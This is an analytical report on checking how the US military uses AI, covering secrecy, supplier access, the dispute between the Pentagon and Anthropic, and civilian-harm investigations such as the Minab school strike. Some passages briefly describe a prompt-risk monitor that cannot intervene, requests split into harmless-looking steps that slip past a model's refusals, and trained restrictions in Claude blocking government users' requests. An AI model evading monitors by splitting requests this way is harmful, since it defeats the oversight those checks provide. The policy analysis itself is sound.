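In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks argues that AI makes the problem of government secrecy worse. Secrecy already makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials act lawfully and competently, to demand reasons and to hold them accountable. Legislators, inspectors general and government lawyers are supposed to check secret programmes on the public's behalf. But if a programme relies on a neural network, even the network's designers may be unable to explain a particular result, so overseers with access to the classified information may still not learn how the system reached it.

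Patel describes some of the consequences that Deeks identifies. Lawyers may struggle to trace the data used to train a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-enabled weapon failed or how much autonomy it had, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

The argument is convincing for only some compliance claims. An aide can find out whether three officials approved the example munition by seeing their signatures, without understanding its neural network. Counting how many tractors the munition attacks in 2,995 trials doesn't require understanding the network either. For both questions, the main obstacle is ordinary secrecy. DOD has declined to say publicly whether any weapon has passed the senior review, and the difficulty of explaining AI is not the reason.

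The opacity of software matters more when investigators want to know why a system made a particular recommendation. Suppose a targeting program ranks a building first, with the explanation that known fighters visited it. An investigator with a security clearance can check whether the visits took place, but not whether they caused the ranking. Deeks warns that a system's explanations may "simply be made up", even if they make sense to a person.

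Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people also give false reasons for their decisions, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks replied that Congress can at least call an official back and keep asking questions. That difference is real, but testers can also examine a program in ways they cannot examine a commander's memory. They can rerun the targeting program with one of the visits deleted, see whether the ranking changes, and repeat this a thousand times with other deletions. This works only if DOD has kept the exact software and data, and it shows which facts affect the result but not whether the result was right.

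Deeks agrees that better explanations would help, but told Rozenshtein that many of the book's concerns would remain. Deeks also thinks Congress can apply pressure without understanding the model. If committees regularly ask why a system chose one target over another, officials will have a reason to buy systems that can provide some explanation. Congress could also withhold money until a system reached a set level of accuracy, which can be measured without explaining the system's choices.

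One of Deeks's proposals is to adapt the rules for covert action, under which the President approves an operation and informs Congress. Patel doubts that this would work well without changes, because those rules assume separate decisions, while AI that supports commanders may run all day and produce many results. Congress would first have to decide which results it wants to hear about.

### What suppliers keep to themselves

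AI sometimes seems unexplainable only because a company has not shared information about it. The Air Force's complaint to GAO about proprietary models, reported in Bot Mutiny, was partly about such information. It may be impossible to explain why a network confuses two vehicles, but the company that trained the network should know which pictures it used.

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to protect this information, since a competitor could copy their methods and an enemy could study the training data for gaps. Those reasons justify not publishing it, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding it from DOD's own testers, who can promise confidentiality and already work with military secrets. DOD could require access in the contract. HSToday's *GAO* reported that DOD was not collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including lessons about contract terms on data rights and testing.

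Access is also a problem with the large general-purpose models that DOD buys from AI companies. DefenseScoop asked the CDAO whether and how it had vetted four such models before awarding contracts, but the CDAO did not fully answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DOD did the checks and kept them private or didn't do them.

Secrecy can hinder DOD's own checks too. The Marine Corps respondent told GAO that DOD's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, though this was one answer about one project in 2025 and DOD may since have made them available. Where the tools are unavailable, staff have to assess software by hand or with other tools. They could also test an unclassified copy of the software with substitute data, but this might miss mistakes that occur only with real drone footage. If an official says that DOD assessed a targeting system with its Responsible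 AI tools, a checker should ask which network and which data the assessors used.

### What unclassified traces can establish

Even a secret programme may leave unclassified traces. For example, the Air Force's public notice in August described the AI classification tools two months before Feinberg's memo. A careful reader would have known what the Air Force wanted and why, but not that DOD would choose the Air Force's system for a small trial that could lead to department-wide use.

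Official publications can also reveal what a system does. An unclassified GAO report describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. NPR published pictures from the same audit that show projects for seeing through camouflage and recognising targets. The pictures establish that DOD is working on these capabilities, but not that the software works or has been used in combat.

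Announcements of new suppliers usually reveal even less about how the military uses AI. In May 2026 DOD announced agreements with technology companies to put their AI models on classified networks. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), officials mentioned uses in warfighting, intelligence and administration, but it was not clear how DOD planned to use the tools. The announcement does not establish that any of these models was choosing targets.

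The table shows what an outsider could learn about the example munition from different traces.

| Trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line | DOD requested money for the munition | Whether Congress provided it and how many munitions arrived |
| Contract notice | Who makes it, and often the price | Whether DOD's testers may see the training data |
| Test schedule | DOD planned a test for a certain month | Whether the test took place and what it found |
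| Answer at a public hearing | What an official claimed on that date | Whether the claim was true |
| Unclassified part of a waiver notice | DOD skipped the senior review, and its stated reason | Whether the munition works and whether anybody has fired it |

Suppose a committee releases the unclassified part of a notice saying that DOD waived senior review of a named munition for twelve months because of an urgent need. An outsider can infer that DOD considered the munition an autonomous weapon that needed the review, since otherwise there would have been nothing to waive. If the maker has been calling the munition semi-autonomous, the notice contradicts that description.

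If budget documents also showed deliveries to a brigade, and a photograph showed soldiers training with the munition, the outsider could conclude that the Army has it. But none of this would show that it had failed a test, that no lawyer had reviewed it or that soldiers had used it unlawfully. An urgent need might justify the waiver, and the test report and legal review might be complete but secret.

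Before publishing an accusation, an outsider should look for an innocent explanation and check whether the evidence rules it out. For example, an official's offer to answer only in a closed session suggests that part of the answer is secret, not that the official is admitting wrongdoing.

Information missing from a public report isn't necessarily secret. GAO's 2023 review of AI across the government left out DOD, and GAO said this was because it had recently published other reports on the department's use of AI.

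## What suppliers and courts can check about lawful use

Suppliers and courts are less able to catch unlawful use of military AI than one might expect, given that the company that built a system knows the software best and a judge can order officials to produce documents. A 2026 dispute between DOD and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put a good deal on the public record about what each can check.

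### How "lawful use" became a contract term

AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their models, which lists what customers agree not to do. A customer can break the policy without breaking any law. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by a federal trial court, describes the policy that applied to DOD. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

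In autumn 2025, DOD and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. DOD asked the company to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into DOD's contracts for AI services generally.

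Under such a clause, DOD may use a model in any lawful way, including ways its maker considers unsafe. For example, DOD could have built Claude into an autonomous weapon without breaching the clause, provided it first completed the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

### The dispute between DOD and Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave DOD a different reason for each restriction. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location data from millions of phones, and a model could turn the data into a file on each owner. He repeatedly offered to help DOD move to another supplier if it preferred one.

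DOD's main objection was that a company should not decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for DOD, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that DOD call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record connect this episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told DOD that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

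DOD is right that a commander cannot phone a company in the middle of an attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of critical software should not keep control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's case is stronger on reliability than on surveillance law, because a model's maker may know of failures that the customer has not yet seen, while Congress is better placed than a company to fix an outdated statute.

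On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it didn't, DOD would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave DOD and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

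On 4 March, the day after the date on the formal determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The California judge pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Claude was also still running in Maven while US forces struck Iran, according to the people who spoke to Manson.

### Two courts and two procurement laws

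DOD had sent Anthropic two letters under different statutes, which the company had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The California court suspended one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other on 8 April and ruled for DOD, two to one, on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

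| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that statute? | No | Yes |
| Why DOD acted | To punish public criticism, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
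| Fair procedure | DOD should have heard Anthropic first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Lawfulness of any weapon or strike | Not at issue | Not at issue |

The two courts' findings can both be true because they concern different stages of a model's development and use. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once DOD has deployed it, and DOD conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before deployment, which had already blocked some requests from government users. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's remark that DOD cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would always depend on the company for the next version. DOD and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which would probably expose a crude restriction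 but might miss a subtle one.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since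 2018. DOD appealed the March order to another court, the Ninth Circuit, so the litigation could continue for a long time.

The litigation will not settle whether DOD uses AI lawfully. The D.C. Circuit decided that DOD could exclude a supplier, so its ruling is not proof that Claude's military uses were lawful. The California ruling is equally poor evidence that DOD planned an unlawful use. That court accepted that DOD is free to choose its suppliers, so DOD could still buy only from companies that accept "any lawful use" even if Anthropic won completely.

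### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 DOD announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports, such as one by the German broadcaster DW, listed seven, leaving out Oracle. DOD said the systems would help staff combine data, understand situations and make decisions, and that using several suppliers would keep it from depending on one.

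Published descriptions of the terms vary. A New York Times story in the Miami Herald reported, citing DOD, that the companies had accepted "any lawful use". A Reuters story in Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, relayed a report that Google's agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". The last phrase sounds the broadest because it is not limited to operations, but a checker would need the full contracts to know whether other terms narrow these phrases.

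The full text is worth checking for a reference to Directive 3000.09. A clause that required compliance with the directive would be more specific than "lawful", since breaking a directive is not in itself illegal. If the clause referred to whatever version was in force, rather than to the 2023 text, DOD could loosen the supplier's contract by revising its own policy. A reference to the directive's rules on autonomous weapons would add little for a model that only ranks targets for an analyst.

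### What a contract clause verifies

A "lawful use" clause shows that two parties agreed on a limit, but it is not evidence that anyone has kept to it. DOD already had to obey the law, so the clause adds no new duty about how to fight, although it may give the supplier grounds to complain under the contract if DOD breaks the law.

Suppose a company supplies the recognition model for the example munition under such a clause. A brigade uses the munition in a farming valley, and the munition destroys three tractors. Whether DOD has breached the contract depends on what the commander knew and what military advantage they expected. The commander and DOD's lawyers judge that first. To challenge their judgement, the company would have to learn of the strike, get the records and persuade somebody with authority over the contract that DOD's lawyers were wrong.

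Suppose instead that the contract forbids the munition to attack unless a soldier has approved the target. An inspector could find a breach by comparing the list of attacks with the list of approvals, without deciding any question about the law of war. A narrow restriction like this is much easier to check, but it also rules out some lawful attacks.

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare falls between the two. Compliance depends on facts about how the system works, but also on how "autonomous" is defined. If the term means roughly what it means in Directive 3000.09, using a language model to help analysts choose 1,000 targets in Iran does not breach the ban as long as people make the final decisions. So even full compliance with Anthropic's policy would be little evidence that those strikes were lawful.

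Claude reached DOD mainly through other companies' platforms, and it was these companies that agreed to the usage policy. A supplier in that position may have to ask its partner what happened, and the partner has its own contract with DOD to protect.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to DOD or to a main contractor. DOD and the cloud companies then test the model, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in use, the company cannot see DOD's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The court described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

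Training can still block some uses. For example, a model might refuse to choose targets without human approval. But the model has only the information that users give it. If an analyst describes a farm building as a weapons store, the model can't tell from its training that the description is false. It also may not refuse a request that users have split into harmless-looking steps.

DOD's version of Claude includes a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt. The tool cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. An inspector general or a GAO auditor could ask who holds the scores, how long they are kept and whether the prompts are stored with them. The scores could help an auditor decide which prompts to read first, but a high score would not prove that a use was unlawful, because the tool was presumably built to find risky requests rather than breaches of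 the law of war.

The deployed model also stays the same until DOD replaces it, so its test report stays current longer than the example munition's. The prompts, data and software around the model can still change.

Other suppliers may have negotiated more access than Anthropic had. A company that says it monitors military use should be able to say whether its staff can read the prompts or see only totals, such as the number of users, and whether DOD can refuse an audit. Even cleared employees who read a full log would see only the part of an operation that passed through their model, which might not include the drone footage or the commander's reasons.

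Even a supplier with complete access could not provide independent verification, because it built the system and is paid for it. Anthropic's agreement with DOD's AI office was worth up to $200 million. A company with such a contract has a reason not to look closely for problems, though it may also have a reason to exaggerate them if it wants to leave the contract or embarrass a rival. Its logs could be excellent evidence, but someone independent should judge them.

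### The June memorandum's rules for suppliers

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, turned some of DOD's demands into policy for all national security agencies. It calls for contracts to guarantee that no vendor can disable or alter a fielded AI system without federal approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to the government. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum.

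*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an order for "termination for default or for convenience" when companies want to limit how the government uses their products. An agency that ends a contract for convenience normally pays for the work done so far. A termination for default treats the supplier as having failed to perform, which can leave it owing money and make it harder to win other contracts.

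The ban on unapproved changes helps verification. If a supplier could quietly alter the example munition's recognition model, DOD's test report might describe software that was no longer in use. Commanders also need to know that a system will not stop working during an attack. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault must get approval before fixing it, so the memorandum's value will depend partly on how fast agencies give that approval.

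The ban does little to reduce a company's ability to check how its models are used, at least for a company in Anthropic's position, which could not switch off its deployed models anyway. An off switch would have let Anthropic act on a suspicion about how DOD was using Claude, but not find out whether the suspicion was correct.

The rule on ending contracts may do more damage. A supplier without access to logs can learn how its system is used mainly by asking its partners or reading the news. Michael's memo listed an Anthropic executive's question about an operation among the reasons for treating the company as a risk, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the dispute over that operation had left DOD unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask. One question is presumably not a "pattern of conduct", but a company cannot be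 sure how many questions would count as one.

Suppliers' employees can also tell Congress, GAO or an inspector general about a violation of law related to a contract, and federal law protects most employees of defence contractors from retaliation for doing so. They still have to handle classified information properly, and they can report only violations they know about.

### Why courts rarely rule on the weapon itself

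Anthropic could sue because it could point to its own losses, including cancelled contracts. To have standing, the right to bring a case, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A citizen who simply believes that an autonomous weapon is unlawful has no such injury.

Secrecy makes standing harder to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Someone who suspects that AI picked their house as a target faces a similar problem. They know that a missile hit it, but the facts connecting the strike to AI are in DOD's files.

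If a case does go ahead, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. The privilege also protects real secrets, such as how to fool the example munition, but a court that doesn't read a document has to rely on the government's description of it.

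Judges also hesitate to second-guess military decisions. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998. The court treated the justification for the strike as a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case over a drone strike in Yemen on the same grounds. The court did not decide in either case whether the strike was lawful.

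The D.C. Circuit showed the same reluctance in Anthropic's case, although the company was challenging a purchasing decision. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how DOD obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The California judge also owed the government deference on national security but still examined its evidence and found a four-page memo.

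Courts have good reason to show some deference. Judges have no staff to assess a battlefield, and a ruling three years after an attack cannot help the commander who had to decide in a minute. This argument is weaker for questions about procedure, because a judge can check whether three officials signed an approval before a weapon entered service and need not judge anyone's tactics. But it is hard to find a plaintiff whom a missing signature has injured.

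If the example munition destroyed a farmer's tractor abroad, the farmer would have a clear injury but would probably still lose a suit against the US government. The law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. The farmer could ask the military for a payment, but officials often make such payments without admitting fault, so a payment would not establish whether the strike was lawful. If prosecutors charged a soldier over an unlawful attack, a court-martial could examine the attack, but it would consider the software's error rate only as far as it affected the soldier's guilt.

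Lawsuits about other subjects can still produce useful evidence. When Anthropic sued over its exclusion from government business, sworn statements about how DOD receives, tests and runs Claude became public. DOD had a chance to contest them and mostly did not, so they are better evidence than a press release from either side. However, they describe only one supplier's model and don't cover how military personnel use it.

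## Checking how a system was used in a strike

To learn how military personnel use AI, someone has to investigate individual attacks. DOD's approvals, legal opinions and test reports are written before an attack, so they don't record what the commander knew about the location at the time.

Under the law of war, commanders must do what is feasible to check a target, and whether an attack was lawful depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Suppose two commanders each launch the example munition, running the same software, and each attack kills three farmers on a tractor. One commander had drone footage from ten minutes earlier that showed a column of tanks and no other traffic. The other had a report from two days earlier and knew that the harvest had begun. The first attack may well have been lawful and the second unlawful, even though the munition had the same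 approval in both.

An investigator has to find out what information the commander had and what precautions they took, such as looking for civilians, waiting or shrinking the search area. If software helped to choose the target, the investigator also needs its output and a record of what the operator did with it.

### An investigation in order

The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the most prominent recent test of the process. Missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children.

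An investigation usually starts with an allegation from troops, journalists, relatives or a group like Airwars. Federal law requires DOD to give the public a way to submit allegations, but after US forces attacked Venezuela in January, Airwars found that Southern Command had no way to receive them, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The allegation about Minab was too prominent to overlook, but President Trump disputed it, saying in March that Iran had hit the school.

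The command that ran the operation normally makes the first assessment of whether its forces probably harmed civilians. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR for *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The apparent cause was that Centcom had taken the coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database, according to New York Times reporting recounted in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The database still listed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

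If the first assessment points to a serious mistake, a commander can appoint an officer to run a formal inquiry. The Minab inquiry was to include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who fired the missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* calls it independent, but Hegseth announced it as a command investigation, so the investigators answer to the department that carried out the strike. DOD would normally also review the intelligence behind such a strike. CNN reported in July that this review had not happened, and quoted an official who said Centcom had "locked down the investigation".

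The next step is to determine whether the strike broke the law. The investigating officer establishes the facts, military lawyers advise on whether they amount to a violation, and a commander decides whether to accept the findings. Prosecutors can bring a court-martial if there is evidence of a crime. A mistake that kills civilians may not be a violation. After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no breach of the law of war.

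Outsiders can also reach legal findings, though without the military's records. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Anzalone also reports the mission's conclusion that US forces hit the building deliberately, not by accident while attacking the compound. That is consistent with the database error, since forces can deliberately target a building without knowing it is a school. But according to Crust News, the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database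 "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not find the report credible.

Publication is the last stage, and DOD largely controls it. In May Admiral Cooper promised to publish the Minab findings once the inquiry was complete. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that senators demanded their release in July. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November elections, although it had been almost finished for months. DOD does not appear to have published it by early December. By comparison, Centcom attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and published a redacted investigation less than seven months later.

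### What part AI played at Minab

The physical facts are fairly clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that footage showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, and that satellite images show an outdoor play area at the school as early as 2017. As of June, the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians there, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

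The claims about AI rest on unnamed officials and an unpublished report, and at first sight they conflict:

- Investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The article adds that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
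- Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans and not AI, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were built into the platform on which staff develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
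- An analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note was in a system with no link to the targeting database, The Decoder reported.
- The unpublished report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News's account of the Bloomberg story.

Staff might trust software to assemble a target list and still ignore its warnings about the age of the data. The software could then have worked as designed, and the fault would lie with whoever let targets go forward without a fresh check. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) holds the institution responsible and compares the Minab strike with earlier US strikes in Kunduz and Kabul. US forces made similar mistakes in those strikes before they had Maven's current tools, which is a good reason not to assume that AI caused the error at Minab. But AI can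 make this kind of error more dangerous if it helps staff turn database entries into targets faster than anyone can re-verify them.

No outsider has been able to establish whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only displayed coordinates that people had already chosen. Outsiders also don't know who dismissed the alerts, whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the site, or how long the review took. DOD may know the answers if it kept the records.

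### Fewer people to investigate

DOD now has far fewer people to do this work than it had at the start of 2025. In 2022 it adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond better when it occurs. Congress requires DOD to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gives commands expertise and analysis. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to shrink or abolish the centre.

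Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had agreed. The plan's steering committee stopped meeting, commands lost or reassigned staff, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to come into use in October 2025. The Intercept reported that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine, and that Centcom's civilian harm team fell from ten to one. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

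The inspector general concluded that DOD "may not comply" with the policy that the law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure that it does. The Under Secretary for Policy disagreed that the plan was necessary. The Joint Staff said that DOD's components were still meeting their legal duties, but gave the inspectors no new evidence. Just Security interprets the same report as showing that DOD is already violating federal law. The inspector general's wording is safer, because the centre still exists and people can disagree about whether nine staff can perform its duties.

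The department has partly turned to software instead. The centre developed an AI assistant that analyses where civilians are and what they depend on, and in an Army exercise it cut the time these assessments took by 97%. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool built on Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". This is plausible because a commander is more likely to read an assessment that arrives before the attack. But the 97% figure measures only speed, and an assistant that uses an old map could miss a school just as the database did.

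Military lawyers advise commanders before a strike and review the investigation afterwards. In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the most senior of them, saying he did not want lawyers who act as roadblocks. The Intercept (2026) lists their firing among the measures that weakened protection for civilians. Lawyers still advise commands during operations, and no public evidence connects the dismissals with Minab. However, a lawyer who has seen superiors lose their jobs may hesitate to write that a strike broke the law, and people without access to the file would not notice if the lawyer left that finding out.

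### The records an investigator would need

Investigators can't examine the part AI played if nobody recorded it. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven's software had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from the parked car it hit. DOD later admitted one civilian death in the strikes, and its letter of condolence to al-Rawi's brother did not mention the circumstances.

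Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the civilian's death, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first, because if the military's files don't record the use of AI, an investigation would find no indication of it even if AI had been used. Airwars says that none of the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments it has reviewed examined the technology used to choose the target.

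DOD accepts that it killed al-Rawi, and one of its officials linked that night's strikes to AI, but the claim that AI contributed to his death remains unproven. The table lists the records that would help settle such a case.

| Record | What it would let an investigator check | Nearest published duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the test report covered the software in use | Directive 3000.09 requires tests of changed weapons, but not a note of the version used in each attack |
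| Inputs, with their dates | Whether the images, database entries or prompts were current | General federal records law |
| Output and confidence score | What the operator saw, and how certain the software seemed | A standard label on intelligence products that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes with AI |
| Time spent on human review | Whether the reviewer could have examined the evidence | None specific |
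| Overrides and dismissed alerts | Whether operators ever disagreed with the software or ignored its warnings | None specific |

No published US rule appears to require DOD to keep any of these five records for every AI-supported strike. Federal law requires agencies to document their decisions and restricts the destruction of records, so some of this information probably survives in ordinary files. But a general duty to preserve records doesn't require a system to create a log. Classified orders may set stricter requirements.

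An investigator can read a confidence score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that a vehicle is a tank only if testers have found that, in similar terrain and traffic, about 95 of every 100 objects with that score were tanks. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. An analyst who relied there on a score that was well calibrated elsewhere could be badly wrong, so the investigator needs the test data as well as the score.

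The investigator also needs complete, unaltered records. An operator's screen may show only the final recommendation, while the supplier's platform, the intelligence agency and the command each hold part of its history. Staff could edit an ordinary log after a bad strike, which is the reason for using tamper-evident logs.

### Why a recorded approval proves so little

Officials often answer questions about AI by saying that a human approved every target. An investigator can confirm from a log that someone pressed the button, but that person may have done so without considering the target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead an analyst to approve a target that the software wrongly proposed, or to overlook a danger because the software did not flag it. This bias is likely to be strongest when the software is usually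 right, because the analyst then has little practice in catching its mistakes.

Suppose two analysts each receive 100 suggested targets, ten of them wrong, and each approves 95. The first examines the pictures and rejects five, all of them wrong. The second barely looks and rejects five more or less at random, so probably catches at most one of the wrong ones. Both logs show 95 approvals and five rejections, but the first analyst has approved five wrong targets and the second probably nine or ten.

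In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call made this problem widely known by reporting on Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Their account relied on unnamed intelligence officers. According to Airwars's summary, Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each and having "zero added-value as a human". At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about five 40-hour weeks.

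The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, the tool contains information about suspected militants and people approve the strikes. The accounts differ on how much those people examine, and outsiders can't settle this without knowing how long the reviews took and what evidence the analysts opened. The 20 seconds that the officer reported may also apply only to one team at one stage of the war.

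Speed raises a similar doubt about US operations. The then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. One person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. That pace doesn't prove the reviews were hasty, since many people share the work and planners may have prepared some targets months or years earlier. But former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

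People made fatal mistakes before AI, as they did in Kabul, and taking software away would not necessarily protect civilians. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, so some of it went unreviewed. Software that searches such footage might find a school bus as well as a rocket launcher. The alternative to a hurried check of the software's suggestion is often no examination at all.

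DOD could measure whether its reviewers exercise judgment. During exercises, a trainer could add known mistakes to the system's suggestions, such as 20 tractors labelled as tanks, and count how many each analyst catches. An analyst who catches only two is not checking the suggestions, regardless of what the approval log shows. The trainer could then shorten the time allowed for each picture to find the speed at which analysts stop catching mistakes. Commanders could use the result to limit how many suggestions one person handles in an hour.

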